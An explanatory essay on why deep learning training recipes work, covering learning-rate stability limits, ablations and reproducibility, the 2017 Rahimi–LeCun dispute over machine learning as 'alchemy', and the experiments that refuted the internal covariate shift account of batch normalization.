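# Reproducing deep learning recipes without knowing why they work

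## Training recipes and what it means to know why one works

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind current language models, image generators and speech recognisers. Engineers choose a network, which is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. They do not write the rules that turn inputs into outputs. The recipe is all the choices they make: the network's architecture, how the data is handled, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights), the settings, and the order of the steps. A trick is a single component or setting that people adopted because it improved results.

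Few teams design a recipe from scratch. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a training guide from Hugging Face, which publishes open models, notes that the first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, Llama 3 from Llama 2, and Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3. The guide recommends this practice because a team that starts fresh has to rediscover every problem itself. But a team can copy a solution without knowing why it works, which is roughly what critics meant in 2017 when they accused the field of alchemy.

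### One training run

A language model, for example, is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Each training step begins with a batch of text from the data. For each position, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at a single position is about 0.7 if that token got a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it got 0.01.

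Next comes the gradient. For each weight, the program works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The update moves every weight the opposite way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far the step goes. The program then draws another batch and repeats the process many thousands of times. The procedure is short enough that Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, fitted a complete small version, with data, network, optimizer and training loop, into 200 lines of plain Python. He wrote that everything else is "just efficiency".

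Choices make up most of a recipe. The playbook's baseline for its own experiments is a network with about a billion weights in 16 layers. It trains on 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics, for 20,000 steps of about 1.5 million tokens each. The learning rate rises from zero to 0.0005 over the first 2,000 steps (warmup), then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The optimizer, AdamW, adapts the step size separately for each weight and shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay), and it has settings of its own. Engineers call all such numbers hyperparameters because a person sets them, rather than the training process.

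The playbook notes that the same three AdamW settings recur in Llama 1, 2 and 3 and in three generations of DeepSeek models. One of its writers says nearly everyone uses AdamW because "people are lazy", then adds that it has worked well at many scales and that a replacement is expensive to test. The playbook also warns that somebody may have picked a published learning rate early in a project and never revisited it.

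### The learning rate and its limit

One hyperparameter has an explanation that fits in a few lines of algebra. Suppose the network has a single weight x and the loss is a parabola, L = h x² / 2, with its minimum at zero. The number h is the curvature: the larger it is, the steeper the walls. The gradient is h x, so one step gives

x_new = x − lr × h x = (1 − lr h) x

where lr is the learning rate. Every step multiplies x by the same factor, 1 − lr h. If the factor lies between −1 and 1, x shrinks towards the minimum. If it lies below −1, each step jumps across the valley and lands further up the other side. The boundary is lr = 2/h. With h = 10 the limit is 0.2, and a start at x = 1 goes as follows.

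| Learning rate | Factor per step | x over the first steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 |

A learning rate of 0.1 happens to land exactly on the minimum, while a rate of 0.25 multiplies the loss by 2.25 at every step.

With more than one weight, each direction has its own curvature, and the steepest direction limits the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl of curvature 20 along one axis and 1 along the other. The limit is 2/20 = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, both coordinates shrink. At 0.11, the shallow coordinate still shrinks by 11% a step, but the steep one grows by 20% a step and the run diverges. Lowering the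 rate prevents this but slows progress along the shallow direction, so builders want the highest safe rate.

Near the current weights, a bowl approximates a real network's loss. Sharpness is the bowl's largest curvature, which is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). If the sharpness exceeds 2/lr, plain gradient descent would diverge on the bowl. On the real loss, the sharpness changes as the weights move, and Cohen and colleagues found that it tends to settle around 2/lr during training.

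Sharpness is hard to compute for a very large model, so *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* and similar work rely on substitutes. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) gets one by dividing 2 by the smallest learning rate that would make the loss rise at the next step. For the parabola above, that learning rate is 0.2, which gives 2/0.2 = 10, the value of h.

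Training at full scale follows roughly the same pattern, from too slow to fine to explosive. Hugging Face trained its billion-weight baseline at four learning rates. At 0.0001 the loss fell steadily but slowly, at 0.0005 and 0.005 the model did about equally well, and at 0.05 the loss shot up almost immediately and never recovered. The 2/h rule does not give these numbers because it holds for plain gradient descent that uses all the data at every step, and these runs used AdamW on batches.

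### Three things a builder may know

Hugging Face later chose a learning rate of 0.0002 for SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. In trial runs, 0.0002 clearly beat 0.0001, while 0.0003 did only slightly better than 0.0002 and added some risk of instability. The choice was sound, and the team didn't need a theory to make it.

A builder in this position may know up to three things about a recipe: that it produces a good model, which parts it needs to do so, and the mechanism by which each part has its effect. People can know that a recipe works without knowing the rest, and they can know which parts are necessary while having no idea of the mechanism, or a false one. Such cases are common in medicine. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a randomized trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery while leaving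 its mechanism of action entirely open.

A false idea of why a recipe works also does no harm as long as the builder copies the recipe exactly, but it causes problems when they change something.

That suggests a test for whether somebody has an explanation, which philosophers of science have worked out. On the interventionist account, which the encyclopedia credits chiefly to James Woodward, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E only through C. An explanation must therefore let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" by giving the value E would have taken if C had been different. A wire's charge and shape help explain the electric field around it, but its colour does not, because repainting the wire would leave the field unchanged.

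The parabola passes this test. Cohen and colleagues show how the limit on the learning rate changes when a builder adds momentum, a common trick in which each step carries over a fraction β of the one before. Polyak momentum raises the limit from 2/h to (2 + 2β)/h. Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient a little ahead of the current position, changes it to (2 + 2β)/(1 + 2β) divided by h. With h = 10 and the usual β = 0.9, Polyak momentum raises the limit from 0.2 to 0.38, so the rate of 0.25 that blew up in the table now converges. Nesterov momentum lowers the limit to about 0.14, so the rate of 0.15 that converged now blows up. A builder who knew only that "momentum helps" could not have predicted that the two variants would move the limit in opposite directions.

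A causal explanation of a recipe, in this sense, correctly predicts what happens when part of the recipe changes, and explains why. It need not hold everywhere. The encyclopedia's example is Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to its extension. The law fails if the spring is stretched until it breaks, but it holds over some range of extensions and is explanatory within that range. Philosophers call this range the law's invariance. An explanation in deep learning can likewise hold for one optimizer or one size of network. But it must do more than list the changes people have already tried, since a list doesn't predict the effect of the next change.

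Philosophers disagree about how much mechanism an explanation needs. Some, including Carl Craver, hold that an explanation that leaves out relevant detail is only a sketch. Others reply that leaving out detail can be harmless and sometimes improves an explanation. The second view seems right for recipes. The 2/h rule omits everything about the chips that do the arithmetic, and this doesn't hurt anyone choosing a learning rate.

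### Reruns and rebuilds

The claim is about people who build a system again, so it matters what they had to work from. A rerun reproduces a published result with the original code, while a rebuild reproduces it with new code written from the description.

Researchers tend to say they are "reproducing" a result whether they rerun the original code or rebuild it from scratch, and they use the word for much else too. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 and sorted them into eight topics, including model selection, label quality and incentives for rigour. Following the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), they use "reproducibility" when a different team uses the original code and data, and "replicability" when a different team uses different code, different data or both. A rebuild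 therefore falls under replicability. Even researchers who define the terms can use them inconsistently. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, adopt the ACM's definition and, a paragraph later, use "reproducibility" for the success of a researcher who wrote all his code from scratch.

Rerunning a recipe's code and rebuilding the recipe from the paper require different knowledge. A rerun can succeed even if the person running it knows nothing about the recipe, because the code includes every part, even those nobody has noticed. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that implementation details often appear only in the code because the paper lacks space, and that it is not uncommon for the code to do something other than what the paper describes. Someone rebuilding from the paper has to fill these gaps. A successful rebuild is therefore decent evidence that the written description, together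 with the builder's general skill, covers the parts that matter. It is not yet evidence about why the recipe works, because a builder can follow the description, and even fill in a missing step, without knowing why.

### What removing a part shows

Researchers use ablations to find out which parts a recipe needs. They remove or replace one part, leave the rest unchanged, and measure the effect. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) traces the idea to neuroscience, where many early insights into brain regions came from patients with damage to one region.

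Without ablations, readers can credit a gain to the wrong change. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticises papers that propose many changes at once when only one produced the gain, which leads readers to think all of them are necessary. It cites a series of published improvements in language modelling that had been credited to new network designs. When other researchers tuned the hyperparameters of a 1997 design with equal care, the older design outperformed the new ones.

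A clean ablation shows that the removed part made a difference in the setting tested, if that difference exceeds seed noise. Seed noise is the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting values and data order.

Whether a part helps can depend on the setting in which it is tested. On the parabola with h = 10, a run with a learning rate of 0.25 converges with Polyak momentum of 0.9 but diverges without it. At a learning rate of 0.1, the run reaches the minimum in one step without momentum, but oscillates around it for dozens of steps with momentum. Both results are correct, but neither gives the formula that reconciles them. A builder who knew the formula could have skipped both experiments. Removing parts one at a time can also make two useful parts look useless if either would do the job alone.

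Real recipes have many more parts than this, and the playbook warns that they often interact in nonlinear ways. Its rule is to change one thing at a time, keep what helps, and test the next change against the new baseline, so every verdict depends on the order of testing. The tests may also be far smaller than the final run. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the ablations used to choose the model's data mixture trained on 50 to 100 billion tokens, while the final run used 11.2 trillion, over a hundred times as many. In the team's experience, a change that hurts at small scale can be ruled out with confidence, but one that helps may not keep helping at larger scale.

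Knowing that a system needs a component would not explain what the component does, even if researchers could run unlimited ablations. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrates this on the chip of an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game when disabled, because they implement simple operations, such as addition, which that game happened to need at start-up in a way that the others did not. A naive reader of the data would wrongly conclude that some of these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

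Lipton and Steinhardt insist on ablations but call them "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method", and add that the compute required can make them impractical. The ablations for SmolLM3 took 115,200 GPU hours, about two fifths as many as the main training run, and Hugging Face still advises against trying to test everything. Builders carry most of an inherited recipe into the next model without testing it.

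## The 2017 charge that machine learning is alchemy, and the replies

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won the "test of time" award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. The award was for their paper on random features, a method from the previous decade that comes with mathematical guarantees. In the acceptance speech, which the two had written together, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. The audience applauded for 40 seconds, as Hutson reported in the *Science* news story *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018). Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong.

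### Rahimi's argument

Rahimi wrote that "Alchemy worked", so his comparison was not a claim that machine learning fails. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him crediting alchemists with inventing metallurgy, medicines, textile dyes and modern glass-making. Alchemists also believed that they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches cured diseases. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, a news report on the dispute, he added that the Scientific Revolution had to dismantle 2,000 years of alchemical theory.

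People can get good results from a practice while holding false theories about it, so the results are no evidence for the theories. Rahimi thought machine learning, like alchemy, was in this position. He granted that the field had become reproducible, but said that researchers understood their tools less than before. One of his examples was batch normalization, a popular layer that rescales the numbers passing through a network. He doubted the standard explanation of it. This lack of understanding worried him because people were now building systems that, in his words, "govern healthcare and mediate our civic dialogue", and he wanted such systems to rest on verified knowledge.

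Synced's reporter described Rahimi's charge as the black box problem, meaning that nobody can say why a trained model gives a particular answer, but Rahimi told Hutson that he meant "an entire field that's become a black box". Hutson also separates the charge from the reproducibility problem, where researchers fail to get each other's results. The charge concerns what researchers know about the recipe, so it would stand even if every published result could be repeated.

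It is less clear whether understanding had declined. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Rahimi and Recht, 2017), a written follow-up a week later, described "the growing gap" between the field's understanding of its techniques and its practical successes. That is a weaker claim than decline, since the gap also grows when understanding improves more slowly than results do.

### A network that gradient descent could barely train

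In his speech, Rahimi described an experiment on about the simplest possible two-layer network, which only multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. The correct answers were the same input multiplied by a fixed matrix A, so the network could fit the data perfectly if its two matrices multiplied to A. Gradient descent made quick progress at first and then became very slow. An older method, Levenberg-Marquardt, found the solution.

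The trouble lay in A, which had a condition number of 10^20. The condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches any input. A version with one weight per layer shows why it matters. Let the network compute a·b·x when the right answer is s·x, with inputs of unit size, so that the loss is

L = (s − ab)² / 2

At the balanced solution, where a and b both equal √s, the curvature along the direction that changes the product is a² + b² = 2s. This is 2 for a strong component of A with s = 1, and 0.00002 for a weak one with s = 0.00001. By the 2/h rule, the strong component limits the learning rate to 1. At a rate of 0.5, the error in the strong component disappears almost at once near the solution, but the error in the weak one shrinks by 0.001% a step and takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

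Levenberg-Marquardt avoids this by dividing each step by the curvature plus a small damping number λ. On a parabola with curvature h, the step becomes

x_new = x − h x / (h + λ) = λ x / (h + λ)

On the bowl with curvatures of 20 and 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.09 shrinks the shallow coordinate by 9% per step. Levenberg-Marquardt with λ = 0.1 shrinks the shallow coordinate by 91% per step and the steep one by 99.5%.

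A colleague objected that the example's condition number of 10^20 seemed high. It is high, because ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and a change of one part in 10^20 disappears in rounding. Rahimi and Recht reran the example with a condition number of 10^5 and published the code. They reported similar behaviour, so the example doesn't depend on the higher number.

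The Levenberg-Marquardt result proves little about large networks. In its standard form, the method uses a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which means 10^18 entries for a billion weights. Rahimi and Recht themselves pointed out that a faster optimizer would not necessarily give a better model. Builders adjust their architectures until gradient descent or a variant of it can fit them, so a method that lowers the training error faster can do worse on new data. In their view, the models in use are the ones that happened to work with gradient descent, which is not especially good for learning in itself.

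If people have selected the parts of a recipe because they work together, a builder who copies the whole recipe benefits from that selection without knowing about it. If the builder then swaps out the optimizer, they may lose the benefit and not know why.

Rahimi had also shown three reports of training runs that broke after tiny changes. One came from a colleague named Boris, whose training failed when someone changed how the software rounded numbers. Another colleague later traced the cause to Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient:

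new average = β2 × old average + (1 − β2) × gradient²

Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, after correcting for the average's starting value of zero. The average's decay rate, β2, is usually 0.999, but the new rounding turned it into 1. New gradients then added nothing to the average, and Adam divided by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was a software bug, not a flaw in the algorithm. They stood by the other two reports, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different solutions.

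So the critics had given a wrong explanation for a failure, on a slide about how poorly people understand failures. Their mistake weakens the slide but, if anything, supports their charge that machine learning is alchemy.

### LeCun and the steam engine

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, agreed that understanding is good. But he wrote that inventing new methods, "and yes, new tricks", is another important goal, and that invention usually comes first. His examples were the telescope, which preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine (thermodynamics), the airplane (aerodynamics), and radio (information theory). He wrote that blaming the field for lacking a theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He thought theory usually came later because theorists prefer simple phenomena and won't take on a complicated one until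 it has practical importance.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, rejected the comparison in 2023. He told VentureBeat, in *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, that such engineers had always built on natural science. A dam builder, he said, knows what a dam needs to block a stream or a river because theory covers the basic dynamics at any size. This is true of modern dams but not of early steam engines. Watt's engines ran for decades before Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824.

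LeCun is right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics, but his example also supports Rahimi's argument. Watt measured where the steam went in a model of an older engine, found that reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted most of it, and added a separate condenser so that the cylinder could stay hot. Simple experiments gave him a causal explanation of the waste without a general theory of heat. Thermodynamics later let engineers answer questions that such experiments could not settle, such as how efficient an engine can be. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, no engine can turn more than 1 − 293/373, or about 21%, of the heat into work.

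LeCun also argued that the attitude behind the speech was harmful, because it had already led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years despite ample evidence that they worked. The older methods had convex losses, which are shaped like a single bowl, so researchers could prove that training would reach the bottom. They had no such proof for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. People therefore worked on "provable" methods, among which LeCun included "1957-style random feature methods", apparently a dig at the paper that had just won the award. He compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else.

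This is the most serious objection to the speech, because if it is right, demanding explanations can do harm. In a 2023 post quoted in the essay *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing*, LeCun said neural networks were neglected between 1995 and 2010 and blamed blind trust in theoretical results that proved irrelevant. He experienced this neglect firsthand, as one of the people whose work others ignored. But small datasets and slow computers also held neural networks back in those years, and he does not try to separate these causes in his reply.

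In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes how the neglect of neural networks ended. About fifteen years earlier, he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were trying to revive interest in them. He recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers showing better speech recognition, basically every mobile speech system used a neural network. Engineers evidently adopted the method without proofs once the results were good enough, which supports his view that artifacts come before theory. The quick adoption also makes it a bit harder to believe that calls for rigour could bring about the same neglect again, now that the results are so strong.

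### Where they disagree and where they only seem to

Much of LeCun's reply attacks a demand for mathematical theory that Rahimi and Recht had not made. Huszár (2017), in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, also thought that LeCun ended up arguing against points absent from the talk, though he found LeCun's points about tricks, evidence and theory good. Rahimi and Recht then explained that the most important part of the rigour they wanted was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", meaning controlled experiments like those physicists run, rather than trying things until something beats a benchmark. They also denied wanting the field to slow down.

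Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun*, written within hours of LeCun's post, described the problem as one of pedagogy and said that "math for math's sake won't help". Rahimi argued that newcomers see researchers discuss whole models and never learn about the small building blocks, so the work looks like magic. He agreed that alchemical approaches are important because they speed people up and fix immediate problems. He said LeCun and some of his own colleagues at Google had an impressive skill at this, which he attributed to the number of experiments they had run. He asked them to pass it on as "pedagogical nuggets: simple experiments, simple theorems".

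This answer makes the charge narrower than it sounded on stage. An expert who can reliably predict how a change will affect a training run has part of a causal explanation, even if they can't put it into words. If such experts exist, then there is some knowledge of why recipes work, and the people who copy the recipes lack it because nobody has written it down. But an expert's intuition may only be a good memory of past runs, which would fail on a new kind of change. Neither Rahimi nor LeCun offered a way to tell whether an expert has a partial explanation or only a good memory.

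LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that the nuggets exist. According to Synced, he answered that simple theorems specific to neural networks may be impossible, for the same reason that nobody has analytical solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow or to the three-body problem. He and Rahimi therefore disagreed about how much of deep learning can be reduced to small, general statements. Engineers predict fluid flows very well without analytical solutions, by simulating the equations and experimenting on scale models. The limit on the learning rate turned out to be the kind of nugget Rahimi wanted. It consists of a few lines of algebra about a parabola, plus experiments by Cohen and colleagues four years later that showed how real networks behave near that limit.

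Rahimi and Recht also disagree with LeCun about what counts as a good reason for using a method. They consider "because it worked" a justification of last resort. LeCun sees nothing wrong with choosing the method that works better before anyone understands it. He told Hutson he worried that moving too much effort from new techniques to understanding could slow innovation. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," he said. "Engineering is messy." Recht told Hutson that the field needs both kinds of work. In practice, he and LeCun seem to differ over how much effort each kind should get, though neither gave a figure.

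Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, defends searching under the street light in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He argues that someone who wants to understand the terrain can sensibly start where the light is and work outward. Rahimi's two-layer network is an example. Barak grants that LeCun is right when the goal is practical. He cites Jack Edmonds, who defined polynomial time, a standard criterion for an efficient algorithm, but warned in the same paper against letting any rigid criterion hold back useful algorithms that fail it. Barak also tells his students that cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman was much like alchemy.

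### Speculation presented as explanation

In April 2018 Rahimi returned to the subject in *Winner's Curse?*, a short workshop paper with D. Sculley and other colleagues. They argued that empirical standards had not kept up with the pace of results, and gave examples where they thought this had slowed progress. One was a leading system for translating English into German and French. Hutson reports that it translated better and more efficiently after other researchers removed most of its complexity, so its original builders had evidently misjudged what the extra parts contributed.

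The paper's main remedy was ablation. It also recommended "sliced analysis", which breaks a score down to see whether a gain in one area hides a loss in another, and said researchers should test many settings and report all the results. Live Science adds that researchers should run basic sanity tests on their programs' output.

Other researchers made similar complaints to Hutson. François Chollet of Google said that people "gravitate around cargo-cult practices" and rely on "folklore and magic spells". His example was the learning rate, which they tune by favourite methods without knowing why one is better than another. Huszár, then at Twitter, said that sometimes the core of an algorithm is technically flawed and the good results come entirely from the tricks on top, the reverse of the translation case. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind blamed publishing, saying that a paper that beats a benchmark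 gets accepted more easily than one that explains something.

Chollet's remark about cargo cults does not apply to all tuning by trial and error. When Hugging Face compared three learning rates for SmolLM3 and picked the best, it had evidence for its choice but no explanation, whereas a cargo cult has neither.

Lipton and Steinhardt made the most careful statement of the charge that July. They complained that authors present explanations that are only hunches as if they were findings, and readers then cite them as findings. Their main example is again batch normalization. Its inventors said that it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", a term they never defined precisely enough to test, and a later paper called the idea "well-known". Steinhardt also cited his own earlier claim that high dimensionality and irrelevant features give attackers more room to fool a model, which he had made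 without running any experiment on dimensionality.

They contrast this with the paper that introduced dropout, a trick that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. That paper includes a long, speculative comparison to sexual reproduction, but puts it in a section labelled "Motivation", which makes clear that it is not a result.

Mathematics can have the same effect as a confident tone. When Lipton was a student, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. Steinhardt admits that he put a theorem of limited relevance in one of his own papers. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors check an explanation by asking whether they would trust it to predict a result or build something that works. This is close to the interventionist test, and a vague account of covariate shift fails it because nobody can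 use the account to predict what a particular change would do.

Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge the case against their own advice. The 2012 paper that started the deep learning boom in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But its results were so important, and its experiments required so much computation, that the ablations may not have been worth waiting for. Early readers compared research to training a network, where following a noisy estimate of the gradient is often faster than computing the exact one, and suggested that a field might also progress faster if it tolerates messy papers. Lipton and Steinhardt answer that most of what they ask for takes only a few extra days, and that careful empirical studies of how to train deep networks helped bring about the boom.

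### The dispute since then

In February 2019 the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a workshop on whether deep learning is alchemy or science. The institute's agenda, *Deep Learning* (2019), includes an abstract by LeCun that is milder than his post, and Rahimi could have agreed with most of it. LeCun still called empiricism "perfectly legitimate", but now added that it is inefficient and that even a conceptual theory "would greatly accelerate progress". He asked the field to find an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning, but warned that general theories have limited practical use.

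The word "alchemy" later took on a different meaning. In a May 2023 talk quoted in a VentureBeat article, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, compared training a network to alchemy. "We did not build the thing," he said of ChatGPT. He said OpenAI had built a process that builds the thing, and that one could study the mysterious result for years. He was talking about the trained model, the black box that Rahimi had set aside. A builder could in principle understand every choice in a recipe and still not understand how the resulting network works. In the same article, Gilbert complained that younger researchers at the language model companies care less about theory than LeCun's generation did. He may be right, but he gave no data to support this.

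Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University used the word "alchemy" with some affection in the title of his 2024 keynote at a NeurIPS workshop, *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*.

Recht has not become an advocate of theory. A slide in *2026 ICML Tutorial* (2026), from another large machine learning conference, quotes him as "skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything". The remark is undated, but it fits the addendum's preference for experiments over theorems. He also still distrusts benchmarks, writing in a later essay that no leaderboard will settle the value of generative AI and that people will judge it by whether they pay for it. Other researchers are more hopeful about theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging.

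These arguments and testimony deserve weight because they come from people who know the work well, but those people also had stakes in the dispute. Neural networks had overtaken the kind of method that won Rahimi and Recht their award, and LeCun had spent years defending neural networks against people who wanted proofs. Rahimi also helped write *Winner's Curse?*, and Lipton and Steinhardt thank him for comments on their draft, so the critics were not fully independent of each other. The critics chose their examples to make a point, and deliberately took them from established researchers, so the examples cannot show how common the problem is. A long ovation suggests that many people in the hall recognised the description, but nobody in the exchange counted how many popular tricks had a wrong explanation, or none. To find out, researchers have to test the explanations trick by trick.

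## Normalization layers: an explanation refuted and a necessity disputed

Rahimi, Lipton and Steinhardt all used batch normalization as an example of a trick with a doubtful explanation. In 2018 a group at MIT tested the explanation, and it failed. Engineers kept using the layer, and many came to believe that deep networks needed some kind of normalization layer. Later results have cast doubt on that belief too, though they vary a lot between recipes.

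### What the layer computes

Each layer of a network passes numbers, called activations, to the next. Batch normalization takes the values of one activation across all the examples in the batch and rescales them:

output = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of those values, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the other weights, so the output can still have any scale and offset.

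Suppose a batch has four images, and one activation takes the values 3, 9, 11 and 17. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the outputs are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Now suppose a training step changes the earlier layers so that the same images give 106, 118, 122 and 134. The mean is 120 and the standard deviation is 10, so the outputs are the same as before.

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced batch normalization in 2015, thought this steadiness was why it helped. Each layer learns from the outputs of the layers before it. As training changes those earlier layers, the distribution of their outputs shifts, and the later layer has to keep adjusting. They called this internal covariate shift, and the title of their paper presents batch normalization as a way to reduce it. They listed other benefits, such as protection against exploding gradients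 and a poorly chosen learning rate, but reducing the shift became the standard explanation.

The arithmetic above shows that the layer holds the mean and variance of its own output steady. This seems to support the explanation, but it doesn't show that networks train badly when these quantities move.

### Putting the shift back

Everyone agreed that removing the batch normalization layer made training worse, but an ordinary ablation could not show whether the layer helped by reducing internal covariate shift, because it removes all of the layer's effects at once. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues instead kept the layer and reintroduced the shift.

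They trained a VGG network, an older standard design for image recognition, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With batch normalization, the network trained faster and classified 83% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 80% without it. They then added random noise to every activation after each normalization layer. They drew a new mean and variance for the noise at every training step, so the distribution of each layer's inputs kept changing abruptly.

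The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one with no normalization, even though its activations were less stable than those of either.

Ioffe and Szegedy claimed that batch normalization stabilizes each layer's inputs, but in the noisy network those inputs were unstable. Even without added noise, they were only marginally steadier with batch normalization than without it. A defender could reply that the next normalization layer rescales its own inputs, so the disturbance can't build up through the network. That would fit the finding that the same amount of noise stopped the network without normalization from training at all, but it wouldn't make the inputs stable.

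The mean and variance may have been the wrong things to look at, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a second definition of the shift. They computed the gradient for one layer, updated all the layers before it, and computed the gradient again on the same batch. They defined the shift as the distance between the two gradients.

The two-weight network from Rahimi's example, with loss (s − ab)² / 2, shows how this works. Let s = 2 and a = b = 1. The gradient for b is −a(s − ab) = −1. Updating only a, with a learning rate of 0.5, moves a to 1.5 and changes the gradient for b to −1.5 × (2 − 1.5) = −0.75, even though b has not moved.

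If batch normalization reduced this kind of shift, the two gradients should be closer together in networks that use it. In the VGG networks, they were about as far apart as without it, or further. The group also trained linear networks of 25 layers, each a 10 × 10 matrix, using all 1,000 training examples at every step. This removed the randomness of batches and the nonlinear functions between layers. The linear network without batch normalization had almost no shift at any point in training. With batch normalization, the two gradients were nearly uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

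This refutation is about as clear as any in the field. Someone could propose a third definition of the shift, but would then have to show that a shift defined that way slows training and that the layer reduces it.

### Smoothness, and what is accepted now

Santurkar and colleagues instead proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the loss and its gradient change more slowly as the weights move. At various points in training, they moved different distances along the gradient and measured how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less in the network with batch normalization than in the one without it. A gradient gives the slope at only one point, so a builder can safely take larger steps if the slope changes little nearby.

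This account also passed a test that the old one failed. If batch normalization helps by smoothing the loss, other normalizers that smooth the loss should help too, even if they don't stabilize the inputs. The group tried three, which subtract the mean and divide by other measures of the activations' size (the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms). All three smoothed the loss and trained about as well as batch normalization, and the ℓ1 version did better in the linear networks. All three also shifted the input distributions more than using no normalization did. The paper concludes that the success of batch normalization "might be somewhat serendipitous".

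Still, the evidence for smoothness is weaker than the evidence against covariate shift. In the comparisons that support smoothness, the smoother network also has the normalization layer, so smoothness could cause the better training or merely accompany it. A test analogous to the noise experiment would keep the layer and make the loss rough.

Two of the group's measurements are also hard to reconcile. In the linear networks, batch normalization smoothed the loss, yet after the earlier layers' weights changed, a layer's gradient pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to its previous one. This may be partly because the smoothness test measures the absolute change in the gradient, so a network with smaller gradients scores better even if their direction changes just as much.

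The group's theorem has a gap as well. For a single layer, it compares the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's outputs, with and without normalization:

‖gradient with‖² ≤ (γ² / σ²) × (‖gradient without‖² − two terms that are never negative)

The two subtracted terms can only lower the bound, but the factor in front can raise or lower it. With γ = 1 and σ = 2, the squared gradient falls to at most a quarter of its value without normalization. With σ = 0.5, the theorem allows it to grow fourfold. The paper reports that σ tends to be large in practice. That may well be true, but then the smoothing depends partly on a fact about typical networks that the theorem does not prove.

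The role of σ also suggests a simpler view of the layer, which is that it cancels any change in the overall scale of the weights that feed it. If all those weights are multiplied by a positive number c, then x, μ and σ also scale by c, so the output (ignoring ε) and the loss stay the same. The loss surface is stretched by a factor of c along these weights, which makes the gradient c times smaller and the curvature c² times smaller. By the 2/h rule, doubling the weights quadruples the highest safe learning rate.

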